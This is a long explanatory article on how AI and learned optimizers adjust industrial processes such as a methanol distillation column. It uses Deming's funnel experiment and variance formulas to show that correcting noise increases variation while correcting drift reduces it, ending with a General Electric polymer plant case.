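# AI optimizers in factories and the danger of reacting to noise

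## What does an AI optimizer adjust in a factory, and what counts as noise?

An AI optimizer is software that sets a plant's temperatures, flows and pressures by a rule learned from data or from simulated trial and error. It is usually used to cut energy use or raise output without spoiling the product. The software may recommend changes for an operator to decide on, which engineers call advisory mode, or make the changes itself, which they call closed loop. Factory processes also vary randomly and constantly, even when nothing is wrong, and this variation is noise. Software that corrects noise as though it had a cause makes the output less steady. Quality engineers call this mistake over-adjustment, and the American statistician W. Edwards Deming called it tampering.

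AI optimizers make ordinary choices. The chemical company Evonik listed a few in its magazine in November 2026: which temperatures are best, how to run a column, and how fluctuating raw materials affect the process.

### The layers of control in a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. *Plantwide process control*, a set of lecture slides by Skogestad, uses the example of a column that splits a feed of methanol and water. Methanol leaves at the top, sells for a good price and may contain at most 1% water. Water leaves at the bottom, sells for little and may contain at most 5% methanol. Once the feed rate, the pressure and the liquid levels are fixed, two quantities are left to adjust. These are the reflux, which is the amount of condensed methanol that flows back down the column, and the boil-up, which is the amount of vapour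 that the heater at the bottom sends up. Increasing both makes the products purer but raises the energy bill.

The plant earns most when the methanol is barely pure enough, since extra purity uses more energy and removes water that could have been sold as methanol. But purity swings, so operators keep the setpoint (the value a controller is told to hold) inside the limit. Skogestad calls this margin back-off. In his numerical case, a product must be at least 95% pure, the analyser may be wrong by one percentage point, and poor control lets the purity swing by two, so the setpoint has to be 98%. Halving the swing would allow 97%. Steadier purity therefore saves money, and an optimizer that adds variation loses some of the savings it makes.

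Four layers of equipment and software act on a column like this. The safety shutdown system overrides the rest. *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and valves or similar devices that then bring the plant to a safe state. On the column, the system might cut off the steam when the pressure climbs too high. In the simulated chemical plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the shutdown logic halts everything at a reactor pressure of 3,000 kilopascals or a temperature of 175 °C. HSE asks that such protection be sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls, which include an optimizer. This separation limits how much harm an optimizer can do, but it does not prevent over-adjustment, which can go on for months well inside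 the safe limits.

Everyday control starts with feedback loops, most of which are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. A PID controller moves a valve according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. One such loop holds the reflux flow at its setpoint and reacts within seconds.

Separate loops work poorly on a distillation column because more boil-up changes the product at both ends. Many large plants therefore add model predictive control (MPC) above the loops. MPC uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different series of moves and picks the lowest-cost series that stays within the limits. It carries out the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Skogestad notes that MPC has existed since the 1970s but is still used mostly in refineries and petrochemical plants.

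The top layer chooses the setpoints that minimize the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products. For the column, these might be 0.7% water at the top and 2% methanol at the bottom. Skogestad (2022) gives typical timescales of an hour for this layer, minutes for MPC and seconds for PID. Each layer sends setpoints to the one below and depends on that layer reaching them, so a badly tuned flow loop in the bottom layer will look like a noisy column from the top layer.

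Learned optimizers mostly work at the top of the control hierarchy. Machine learning can also be used lower down, where it can supply the setpoints or replace the predictive controller, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023). In the PID layer, researchers tend to use it to improve the PID controller rather than replace it, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues report in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025). Skogestad is sceptical of the whole idea. He objects that machine learning needs a great deal of data and that nobody can apply it until the plant has been running for a while. The second objection rules out new plants, but it matters less for an old refinery with years of stored readings.

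### Four kinds of learned optimizer

A reinforcement-learning policy is a function that turns the latest measurements into an action, here a pair of setpoints. In training, the program tries actions, receives a score for each and shifts towards those that score well. Plants cannot let a half-trained program experiment on a production column, so, as *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains, developers train it on a simulator or on past plant records. They can then freeze it. A frozen policy still issues new setpoints every few minutes because the measurements change, but it always responds to the same measurements in the same way. If it overreacts to a stray reading once, it will do so whenever that reading recurs.

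In the second kind, the learned part is a model, fitted to plant data, that predicts how the plant will respond to a change. For example, it estimates how the water content at the top will change over two hours if the boil-up rises by 2%. A conventional optimization routine uses the model to find the best setpoints at regular intervals, and engineers refit the model when its predictions go wrong.

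Other controllers keep learning in service. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish offline learning, which usually ends before the controller enters service, from online learning, which updates the model or the policy during operation. Their tutorial concentrates on offline learning. Bloor and colleagues give examples of online learning. Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy for a bioprocess on an approximate model, then kept training it online so that it adapted to the plant's true behaviour. Zhang and Li used a learning agent to keep correcting a predictive controller's model, for example as a catalyst lost its activity.

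It is hard to say how common this is in working plants, because vendors use their terms loosely. Tan (2026), writing for the vendor Imubit in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, claims "continuously learning" models that adapt to changing conditions. Tan also describes the method, in which a model is trained on years of plant history, an agent is trained by trial and error inside that model, and the system then produces new setpoints every few minutes. A policy that stopped learning before it was installed would fit that description equally well, since it would also compute new setpoints from new readings. On one web page, Imubit first writes that AI-driven approaches "adapt continuously" and later, more cautiously, that AI optimization "can be designed to learn" from new data. A buyer would want to know whether the rule for choosing setpoints changes while the system is in service,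 and who approves the change.

The newest kind of optimizer is an agent built on a large language model. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, put one in charge of a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a program puts the compositions, controller outputs and feed conditions into a prompt. The language model returns a numerical target for each end of the column, with a written reason. Fixed rules check the targets against physical bounds, a limiter slows the change, and an ordinary controller moves the valves. The model's answers may vary even though its weights stay fixed. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input does not always give the same output. The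 optimizer could then add noise of its own by choosing different setpoints for identical readings.

According to the same guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in several other countries, companies typically use language models in their business offices and predictive machine learning nearer the machinery. Rosenthal's agent is therefore ahead of normal practice.

### Which of them retune the process?

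People often say that an AI system "retunes" a plant. To a control engineer, tuning means choosing a controller's gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error, though *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) counts both setpoints and gains as parameters of a PID controller. A needless setpoint change disturbs the column once, and the next change can reverse it, but a needless gain change alters the reaction to every disturbance that follows.

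A frozen policy that only issues setpoints moves targets, as does Rosenthal's agent, and neither retunes anything in the strict sense. An hourly search over a fitted model also leaves the tuning unchanged until somebody refits the model. Controllers that learn in service do retune, because new data change how they respond, and so do language-model agents that pick gains. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes one such system, AgenticControl, in which several agents propose, evaluate and refine the parameters of PID controllers.

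### Common causes and special causes

Suppose the analyser on the methanol column reports the water content every five minutes, and the readings run 0.68%, 0.73%, 0.71%, 0.66% although nobody has adjusted anything. The scatter comes from many small influences, such as the imprecision of the analyser, ripples in the steam pressure and the temperature of the cooling water. This is common-cause variation, or noise, and it has no single cause. If the reflux valve sticks, or a tank of much wetter feed comes on line, the readings move for a specific reason that an engineer can track down, and this is called special-cause variation. Walter Shewhart, who worked out the distinction at Bell Laboratories, wrote of "chance" and "assignable" causes, and the newer names are Deming's (Shraim, 2018, *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*). A third pattern, drift, is a persistent wandering of the average,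 as when deposits slowly build up inside the column. Past readings partly predict drift but not noise.

Noise can still produce bad product. If the water content averages 0.9% with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, about one reading in 44 will exceed the 1% limit even though nothing about the column has changed. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from the US standards institute, separates specification limits, which concern whether the product will do its job, from control limits, which concern whether the process is behaving consistently. A stable process that fails its specification needs to be improved, or to have its average deliberately shifted once, rather than corrected after each bad reading. This distinction is easy to lose in an optimizer because its objective normally bases the penalty on the specification limit.

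Shewhart used the control chart, which he first sketched in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, to tell the two sorts of variation apart. The chart plots readings in order around a centre line at the process average, with limits three standard deviations (three sigma) above and below it. NIST gives an example with ten flow readings that range from 47.6 to 53.6 and average 50.81. Successive readings differ by 1.88 on average. Dividing that by 1.128, a constant for pairs of normally distributed readings, gives a standard deviation of about 1.66, so the limits are 45.8 and 55.8. All ten readings fall inside them, so an operator who saw the flow drop to 47.6 and opened a valve would have been correcting noise. Ten is a small number of readings from which to set limits, however, and Shewhart wanted at least twenty-five samples of four before anyone declared a process stable.

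### The two mistakes

A stable process occasionally crosses its control limits. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, 0.27% of them fall outside three sigma, or about one false alarm every 370 readings. With one reading every five minutes, that is a false alarm about every 31 hours. An optimizer monitoring fifty such measurements would get about 39 false alarms a day.

Shraim describes two mistakes: reacting to common-cause variation as if it had a special cause, which is called tampering, and ignoring a real change because it looks like noise. Readings from a healthy column and from one with a sticking valve overlap, so wherever an engineer sets the alarm limits, some healthy readings fall outside them and some faulty ones fall inside. Tighter limits catch the fault sooner but also raise more false alarms. The table gives the average number of readings before an alarm.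 The three-sigma figures are NIST's, and the two-sigma figures follow from the same normal distribution.

| Control limits | No change (false alarm) | Average shifts by 1 sigma | By 2 sigma | By 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sigma | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 sigma | 22 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With the wider limits, a modest fault on the column, such as a shift of one sigma, would go unnoticed for more than three and a half hours on average. The narrower limits would cut that to about half an hour but raise a false alarm roughly every two hours. Many plants add further rules, such as raising an alarm when eight readings in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. These rules also catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms, about one every 92 readings with the usual set, according to NIST.

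A cumulative-sum chart can ease the trade-off between detecting shifts quickly and avoiding false alarms. It adds up deviations from the average, so small errors in one direction accumulate while random ones largely cancel. In NIST's figures, a one-directional version detects a one-sigma shift after about 10 readings and gives a false alarm only once in 930. The Shewhart chart is quicker for large, sudden shifts.

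Three-sigma control limits are a convention. NIST calls the underlying risk level arbitrary and leaves the choice to whoever bears the consequences of a needless search for a cause. Shewhart expected a person to look for the cause after an alarm. An automatic controller with no threshold responds to every reading, as if its limits had zero width. While the process is stable, each response makes the mistake of adjusting for noise, which Deming used a funnel to show increases variation.

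## Why does correcting every error make a stable process worse?

In Deming's funnel experiment, the experimenter drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target on it and marks where the marble stops. The marble rarely stops on the target, even when the funnel is clamped directly above it. This scatter is common-cause variation. The experimenter may then move the funnel before the next drop, hoping to get closer. The Deming Institute credits Deming with devising the experiment, but according to Georgantzas and Orsini in *Tampering Dynamics*, Deming credited Lloyd Nelson, the director of statistical methods at Nashua Corporation.

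### The four rules of the funnel

*Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes the four rules Deming compared for moving the funnel. Under Rule 1, the experimenter leaves the funnel over the target. Under Rule 2, the experimenter moves it from its current position by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction. If the marble stops 3 cm to the right of the target, the funnel moves 3 cm to the left. Rule 3 uses the same distance but measures it from the target, so the funnel goes 3 cm to the left of the target, wherever it was before. Under Rule 4, the experimenter puts the funnel over the spot where the marble last stopped.

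Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces a table in which Deming applied all four rules to the same fifteen random pushes. The table below summarizes the results, with averages calculated from Deming's numbers. σ² is the variance of the resting points when nobody moves the funnel.

| Rule | Position of the funnel for the next drop | Farthest miss in 15 drops | Average squared miss | Variance in the long run |
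|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the target | 5 | 7.6 | σ² |
| 2 | Moved back from its present position by the last miss | 10 | 20.7 | 2σ² |
| 3 | Opposite the last resting point, measured from the target | 16 | 84.7 | Grows by σ² with every drop |
| 4 | Over the last resting point | 7 | 17.8 | Grows by σ² with every drop |

Rule 2 is the one most people would choose. Olsen teaches the experiment with a toy dart gun, and when the first dart lands to the right of the line, at least some of the class tell the volunteer to aim left. Deming's fifth and sixth drops show how this kind of correction can increase the error. Before the fifth drop, an earlier correction had left the funnel at −2. Chance pushed the marble five units to the right, so it stopped at +3. Under Rule 2, the funnel then moved three units left, to −5. On the sixth drop, chance pushed the marble five units to the left, and it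 stopped at −10. If the funnel had never been moved, the marble would have missed by only five.

Each correction leaves the funnel as far from the target as the last random push, but in the opposite direction. The next result is therefore the new push minus the old one. Because the two pushes are independent, their variances add, so the variance doubles from σ² to 2σ². In Deming's fifteen drops, the average squared miss rose by a factor of 2.7 rather than 2 because the pushes happened to change sign more often than usual.

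Rule 2 widens the spread but leaves the process stable, so a control chart drawn from the readings shows nothing wrong. In *Optional Extras*, Neave (2021) runs a version of the experiment with dice and recommends comparing histograms from Rules 1 and 2 because the effect is otherwise hard to see.

Under rules 3 and 4, the spread never stabilizes. Suppose an operator on the methanol column always calculates the new setting from the target of 0.70% water and ignores the current setting. A reading of 0.76% leads to a setting of 0.64%. If the next reading has no noise, it is 0.64%, and the operator chooses 0.76%. Without further noise, the column would keep swinging between these two values, but each new random error changes the size of the swing. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of drops, so it takes a hundred drops to reach ten times its original size. Georgantzas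 and Orsini therefore overstate the growth when they describe the swings as accelerating. In Deming's table, the misses peaked at 16 and had shrunk to zero by the last drop.

Rule 4 produces a random walk. In Deming's table, every drop from the fourth onwards landed on the same side of the target. Olsen's factory example is an operator who matches the colour of each piece to the previous piece instead of to the original sample, so each small mismatch becomes part of the new standard.

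### How the damage depends on the size of the correction

Ordinary feedback resembles Rule 2, except that a controller usually corrects only a fraction of each error. This fraction is the correction gain, λ, which is 1 in Rule 2.

Write *a* for the offset of the setting, meaning how far the output would be from the target if there were no noise. Write *e* for the noise in the present reading, which has variance σ². The reading misses the target by *a* + *e*, and the controller takes λ times that miss off the setting. The next offset is therefore

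(1 − λ)*a* − λ*e*

Here (1 − λ)*a* is what remains of the old offset, and λ*e* is noise that the controller has copied into the setting. Once the loop has settled down, the offset has the same variance, V, in every period. The noise is independent of the offset, so the variances of the two terms add:

V = (1 − λ)²V + λ²σ², which gives V = λσ²/(2 − λ)

The next reading contains this offset plus fresh noise, so the variance of the output is

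σ² + λσ²/(2 − λ) = 2σ²/(2 − λ)

Two papers on chip manufacturing contain the same result as a special case. Chen and Elsayed, in *Design and Performance Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Mean Estimate*, derive a formula for a process whose average occasionally jumps, and it reduces to this one when the jumps are removed. Su, Yu and Ogunnaike (2008), in *On the interaction between measurement strategy and control performance in semiconductor manufacturing*, give a formula for wandering processes that also reduces to this one when the wandering is removed. Both papers conclude that when a process varies only through noise, the best control is to do nothing.

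The next table applies the formula. Its last column gives the share of output that falls outside tolerances set at three standard deviations of the untouched process. The figures are calculated for normally distributed noise, not measured in a plant.

| Correction gain λ | Output variance | Standard deviation | Share out of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | σ² | σ | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 1.11σ² | 1.05σ | 0.44% |
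| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 1.15σ | 0.94% |
| 1 | 2σ² | 1.41σ | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 4σ² | 2σ | 13.4% |
| 2 | No limit | No limit | Keeps rising |

Small corrections do little harm. Removing a tenth of each error adds only about 5% to the variance, which is worth accepting if the process might also drift. But no positive λ brings the variance below σ².

Averaging the readings first does not prevent this. A controller might estimate the process average with an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives older readings progressively less weight, and then cancel the estimated deviation. This is equivalent to removing a fraction λ of the last error. With λ at 0.2, the three most recent readings have weights of 20%, 16% and 12.8%, newest first. The average is smoother than the readings, but it still moves with the noise, and the output variance is 11% higher than with no adjustment.

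The source of the noise also matters. If all the scatter comes from the analyser, the methanol is steady until the controller starts to act. After that, only the offset makes the product vary, with variance λσ²/(2 − λ). With full correction (λ = 1), this equals σ², so the controller has turned measurement error into real variation of the same size in the methanol. The readings alone would not reveal this, because full correction doubles their variance wherever the noise comes from.

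### What it costs in scrap

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts with tolerances set three standard deviations from the target. About 27 parts fail if nobody adjusts the process, and about 340 fail if the controller fully corrects every error. Full correction doubles the variance, but failures rise more than twelvefold because the tolerances lie far out in the tails of the distribution, where a small increase in spread puts many more parts out of tolerance. The proportional increase is larger for more capable processes. With tolerances at four standard deviations, full correction multiplies failures by about 74, although the failure rate stays below half a percent.

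On the methanol column, full correction would raise the standard deviation of the water content from 0.05 to 0.071 percentage points. About one reading in 13 would then exceed the limit, instead of one in 44. To return to one in 44, the plant would have to lower its average water content from 0.9% to 0.86%, which could mean paying for more energy.

### When the controller misjudges the process

People who adjust by feel can do worse than the formula for full correction predicts. Shraim asked three student volunteers to launch a ball from a catapult that was set to throw about 80 inches. When they left the settings alone, the control limits for the distance were 11.1 inches apart. When they could change the rubber band, the elevation and other settings to hit 80 inches exactly, the limits were 28.1 inches apart, or 2.5 times as wide. Fully correcting every error would have widened limits of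 this type by a factor of about 1.7. The students probably overshot because they did not know how far each change would move the ball. In a final round, they stopped aiming, held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time, and the spread fell to 8.9 inches. This was one small team, and practice may have helped by then, though it had not prevented the wider spread in the round before.

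Controllers face the same difficulty. To decide how large a correction to make, a controller needs an estimate of the process gain, which is how much the output changes when the input changes by one unit. Suppose the software on the column assumes that one extra unit of reflux lowers the water content by 0.05 points, but the actual drop is 0.10 points. The water content is 0.10 points too high, so the software adds two units to remove the whole error. The content falls by 0.20 points and is now 0.10 too low, so the software removes the two units and the content returns to 0.10 too high.

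The software's intended λ was 1, but its actual λ is 2. Without noise the swing would continue at the same size, and with noise the variance grows for as long as the loop runs. In general, the actual λ is the intended λ times the true gain divided by the assumed gain. If the input has twice the expected effect, an intended λ of 0.5 becomes 1, and the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 2σ². Overestimating the input's effect is safer on a stable process, because an input with half the expected effect turns an intended λ of 1 into 0.5. *Stability and Sensitivity of an EWMA Controller* (Ingolfsson and Sachs, 1993) derives a simple condition on the averaging weight and the estimated gain that keeps such a controller stable, even on some processes that drift.

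Late measurements also make the process worse. After the controller corrects an error, the next reading still describes the process before the correction, so the controller corrects the same error again. Suppose the readings arrive one period late, λ is 1, and the process is suddenly one unit off target. With no further noise, the successive offsets are 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and then the pattern repeats. Su and colleagues give the general condition for stability, which requires λ to be below 2 with prompt readings, below 1 with readings one period late, and below about 0.62 with readings two periods late.

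Delay also adds variation well before the loop becomes unstable. When readings arrive one period late, the formula of Su and colleagues gives an output variance for pure noise of

2σ²/((1 − λ)(2 + λ))

At a λ of 0.5, delayed readings raise the variance from 1.33σ² to 1.6σ² and the share of output outside three-sigma tolerances from 0.94% to about 1.8%.

These delays can be long. Su and colleagues describe chip factories in which batches of wafers queue for shared measuring tools, and batch-level corrections are typically a few hours to a day apart. Stability depends on how many adjustment periods the delay spans. If an optimizer changes a setpoint every five minutes using measurements that are an hour late, the delay is twelve periods, and by the same condition the loop becomes unstable once λ exceeds about 0.13.

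Adjusting less often can therefore help. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, each wafer's measurement becomes available three wafers later. A controller that adjusted after every wafer would have to keep λ below 0.62. If it measured and adjusted only at every fourth wafer, each result would arrive before the next adjustment, and the limit would rise to 2. However, the controller would respond more slowly to real changes.

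*On the stability of MIMO EWMA run to run controllers* warns that a wrong gain and a late measurement are worse together. Removing half of each error, a seemingly cautious setting, gives an actual λ of 1 if the input has twice the assumed effect. If the readings are also one period late, the loop becomes unstable at exactly that value.

### The assumptions behind the case against adjustment

The variance formula assumes that each correction takes full effect before the next reading, but a distillation column may respond more slowly. If the controller acts again before the first correction has taken full effect, it corrects part of the same error twice, much as it does when measurements arrive late.

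The formula also assumes the process is already on target. If the average is two standard deviations off target and nobody adjusts anything, the average squared error is 5σ², with 4σ² from the offset and σ² from the noise. Correcting every error in full reduces it to 2σ², so even Rule 2 is better than doing nothing here. Estimating the offset from many readings, shifting the process once and then leaving it alone is better still, because it brings the average squared error close to σ².

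Most of the argument, however, depends on the noise being independent, so that the last error does not help predict the next one. Independence can be hard to check. Chen and Elsayed examined the thickness of oxide layers grown in a furnace at the chipmaker TSMC. A run of 30 readings showed no significant correlation, but the full set of 175 did, and a gentle correction reduced the average squared error by about 8%. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that control does not often increase variance in the continuous process industries.

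## When does adjusting a process reduce its variation?

Adjustment reduces variation when past readings help predict the next error. MacGregor, a chemical engineer at McMaster University in Canada, pointed to decades of very good results from active control in plants that run continuously, such as refineries. According to Georgantzas and Orsini, MacGregor used the funnel itself to show the value of control when the process average drifts. If somebody slowly slides the paper to the left while the marbles fall, an experimenter who never moves the funnel misses the target by more and more. One who corrects every miss in full still scatters the marbles too widely, but keeps up with the target.

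### Why continuous processes drift

Disturbances in a chemical plant tend to last. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) attributes this to mixing tanks, the reuse of recovered chemicals and the slow response of many systems. On the methanol column, a slightly wetter delivery would blend with the feed already in the tank, and the water content at the top might stay a little high for hours. Each reading would then resemble the one before. The plant would probably keep the tank, since mixing also makes the feed more uniform.

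The statistician George Box went further in *Quality Improvement* (Box, 1991), arguing that any process left alone drifts because machine parts wear and operators forget things. He calls a stable world "purely conceptual". His argument rests on the second law of thermodynamics rather than a survey of factories, so the essay does not establish how common troublesome drift is. In *On-Line Process Control*, Kacker and Zhang (2008) also regard drift as the usual state of manufacturing, and conclude that statistical process control methods are inappropriate for adjusting a process as it runs.

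Some of the disagreement between statisticians and control engineers is about unstated assumptions, which Box and Kramer (1992) set out to examine in *Statistical Process Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment*. For example, Gopalachary (1995) reports in *A Feedback Control Algorithm for a Second-order Dynamic System* that some people use "in control" only for independent scatter around a target, while Box and Kramer offer a wider meaning, that future behaviour is predictable within limits. A drifting process can be in control in the wider sense and still benefit from adjustment. The technical-report version of their paper, *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992), uses simple examples to show that the best scheme depends on the disturbance, on how the process responds and on the costs.

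Box likens monitoring to a significance test, which checks whether anything has changed, and adjustment to estimating where the process is now. Adjustment resembles steering a car to keep it near the middle of its lane. An engineer who waits for a statistically significant deviation before adjusting a drifting process can end up with a much larger average squared error than necessary.

### The best correction gain

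The simplest drifting process is a random walk plus measurement noise. Each period, the process average moves by a random step and stays there until the next one. The noise in each reading has variance σ², as before, and the steps have variance *q*σ², so *q* is the ratio of drift to noise.

Suppose *q* is 0.05 on the methanol column, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. The average then typically moves by about 0.011 points between readings, which is too little to notice in the scatter. Over a day of five-minute readings, however, the steps add up to about 0.19 points, nearly twice the gap between an average of 0.9% water and the 1% limit.

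The controller takes a fraction λ of the last miss off the setting, exactly as it did on the stable process. If *a* is the present offset, *e* the noise in the reading and *w* the next step of the drift, the next offset is

(1 − λ)*a* − λ*e* + *w*

The drift adds *q*σ² to the earlier equation for the variance of the offset, V:

V = (1 − λ)²V + λ²σ² + *q*σ², which gives V = (λ² + *q*)σ²/(λ(2 − λ))

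With the fresh noise included, the output variance is

σ² + V = (2λ + *q*)σ²/(λ(2 − λ))

When *q* is zero, this reduces to the formula for a stable process. The table shows the results for *q* = 0.05, with the avoidable variance split into noise that the controller has copied into the setting and drift that it has not yet removed. All figures are multiples of σ².

| Correction gain λ | Copied noise | Remaining drift | Output variance |
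|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 0 | Keeps growing | No limit |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 1.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 2.05 |

A low gain leaves too much drift and a high gain copies too much noise. Setting the derivative of the output variance to zero gives the best compromise:

λ²/(1 − λ) = *q*

For *q* = 0.05, the best gain is λ = 0.2, because 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. The output variance at the best gain is σ²/(1 − λ), which is 1.25σ² here. If the noise and the steps are normally distributed, no other rule that uses only past readings can give a lower variance.

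Without adjustment, the variance of a process that starts on target rises by 0.05σ² per period. It reaches 1.25σ² after five readings and 2.05σ² after 21, which takes less than two hours on the column. By then, even full correction is better than no adjustment. After a day the unadjusted variance is about 15σ².

The best gain rises rather slowly with the amount of drift. It is 0.5 when *q* is 0.5, and only 0.62 when the drift in one period is as large as the noise. Rule 2 of the funnel, which has a gain of 1, is best only if the readings contain no noise.

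Gain also determines how large the controller's adjustments are. With *q* at 0.05, a typical correction at the best gain is large enough to move the output by 0.22σ. Under full correction it is 1.43σ, more than six times as much. Gopalachary, following MacGregor and Box and Kramer, describes feedback control as transferring the predictable part of the variation from the output to the input. On the column, the controller would keep the water content steadier by varying the boil-up. If each change is expensive, it may be worth accepting some extra variation in the output by using a dead band, a range in which the controller makes no change.

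The gain does not have to be exact. In the example, halving the best gain to 0.1 raises the output variance by about 5%, and doubling it to 0.4 raises the variance by about 6%. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013) reports a small simulation of a process whose best gain was 0.5. A controller with a gain of 0.2, which Box and Alberto Luceño suggest for a wide range of practical situations, did nearly as well over the 80 values plotted. By the formula, the lower gain should raise the variance by 25% and the standard deviation by 12%, which is easy to miss in so short a series.

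### Moving averages between production runs

Chip factories use this rule from one production run to the next. Their controllers usually use an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) calls the most widely used method for a tool that makes a single product. After each run, the controller subtracts the recipe's expected effect from the measured result to get a new reading of the disturbance. It adds that reading to the moving average with a weight of λ, then picks the recipe that should cancel the updated estimate.

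In an example from Box, an operator uses only a paper chart to keep the thickness of a thin metal deposit at 80 by changing the deposition rate. Each extra unit of rate adds 1.2 units of thickness. When a reading is 92, or 12 too high, full correction would cut the rate by 10 units. The operator cuts it by 2 because the chart is designed to correct only a fifth of each deviation (λ = 0.2).

The moving average gives the same adjustment. If the previous estimate of the disturbance was zero, the new one is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, and a cut of 2 units cancels it. Suppose the next reading is 86, which is 6 above target. The first cut is already offsetting 2.4, so the disturbance must be 6 + 2.4 = 8.4. The new estimate is 0.2 × 8.4 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.6. This is an increase of 1.2, again a fifth of the latest miss, so the rate falls by one more unit.

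Box calculated that using the chart on a series of 100 thickness readings that drifted badly would have reduced the average squared error more than fivefold. He also showed that the rule is a form of integral control, the "I" in PID. An ordinary, suitably tuned PID loop may therefore already be removing the drift that a new optimizer is supposed to correct.

### A polymer plant at General Electric

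Vander Wiel and colleagues tried this approach on a General Electric production process for polymer resin. Five reactors made batches from shared raw materials. After each batch, a laboratory measured the polymer's intrinsic viscosity, which had a target of 100 in coded units. Staff could correct the next batch by changing the amount of catalyst, normally 50 coded gallons. Some material always stayed in the reactor, and the plant reused its solvents, so successive batches tended to miss the target in the same direction.

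Experienced operators had traditionally chosen the amount of catalyst by judgement. Later, the plant kept a control chart for each reactor, and staff added or removed one gallon of catalyst only when the chart signalled. Operators sometimes overrode this scheme, for example after an extreme reading. The one-gallon step was loosely based on a rule of thumb that each extra gallon raised the viscosity by 0.75 units.

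The researchers collected data on about 450 batches from May and June 1988. For the reactor they describe in detail, they modelled viscosity as the sum of the catalyst's effect, an error that faded over several batches, and independent noise. They also tried adding reactor temperatures and the levels of several chemicals, but none of the larger models explained much more than the simple one.

In the first fit, a gallon of catalyst raised the viscosity by an estimated 1.087 units, rather than the 0.75 units assumed by the rule of thumb. This was weak evidence against the rule by itself, because the estimate had a standard error of 0.223 and was only about one and a half standard errors above 0.75. Later data led the researchers to adopt a figure of 1.5. If the rule was wrong by that much, it was dangerous, because an engineer who used it to remove a miss of three units would change the catalyst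 by four gallons and move the viscosity by six units. The engineer would intend a full correction, but the actual λ would be 2, the value at which the swings no longer die away.

The new algorithm calculated how far the catalyst should be from 50 gallons by taking 0.8 times its previous deviation and subtracting 0.4 times the last viscosity error, measured from the target of 100. If a batch made with 50 gallons came out at 105, the next would get 48 gallons, which should remove three of the five excess units. If that batch came out at 100, the one after it would get 48.4 gallons, because persistent errors fade over time in the model. When a laboratory result was late, the algorithm based its forecast on the batch before.

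The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Only the figures in the "Achieved" column are measurements.

| Year | Batches | No adjustment (reconstructed) | Achieved | Algorithm with prompt results (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 106 | 6.00 | 4.15, by operators | 2.96 |
| 1989 | 213 | 8.62 | 3.48, by the algorithm | 3.37 |

To make the reconstructions, the researchers started with the recorded viscosities, subtracted the estimated effect of the catalyst actually used, and added the estimated effect of the amount another policy would have chosen. They assumed that each gallon changed the viscosity of the next batch by 1.5 units and had no effect on later batches.

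By these figures, the operators in 1988 reduced the error by about 30% compared with a fixed 50 gallons, so their adjustments helped, contrary to what the funnel experiment would suggest. The algorithm would have removed nearly 30% of the remaining error. Even if every laboratory result had arrived one batch late, the algorithm's estimated error would have been 3.66, lower than the operators'.

The 1989 comparison suggests a larger improvement, but it depends heavily on the assumed strength of the catalyst. If a gallon was worth less than the assumed 1.5 units, the algorithm had less drift to cancel than the reconstruction implies, and 8.62 is too high. With the first estimate of 1.087, the figure would be about 6.7, provided the achieved errors were unrelated to the catalyst settings. That is still nearly twice the achieved error of 3.48. The improvement between the two measured figures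 is much smaller, from 4.15 to 3.48, or 16%, but the process seems to have become more variable between the two years.

Once the algorithm was running, Vander Wiel and colleagues noticed that it sometimes specified too much or too little catalyst for batch after batch, so they added a cumulative-sum chart for each group of reactors to monitor the controlled viscosity. They quote an earlier warning from MacGregor that automatic control strategies "might be thought of as bandaids that hide things" in need of improvement. Their own algorithm masked faults by cancelling about three-quarters of any lasting shift. For one group, they designed the chart to detect a shift of 2.8 units in the controlled viscosity, which corresponded to a shift of 10.9 units in the underlying process.

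Staff used the chart to find two faults. One was a feed valve that left catalyst in the charging line, and the viscosity spiked when certain reactors came on or off line. Most of the other alarms coincided with thermal events, and an engineering study confirmed that the plant sometimes could not transfer heat fast enough for the reaction. Engineers reprogrammed the temperature control, which by itself reduced the variation significantly, and the company began a major modification of the heat exchangers.

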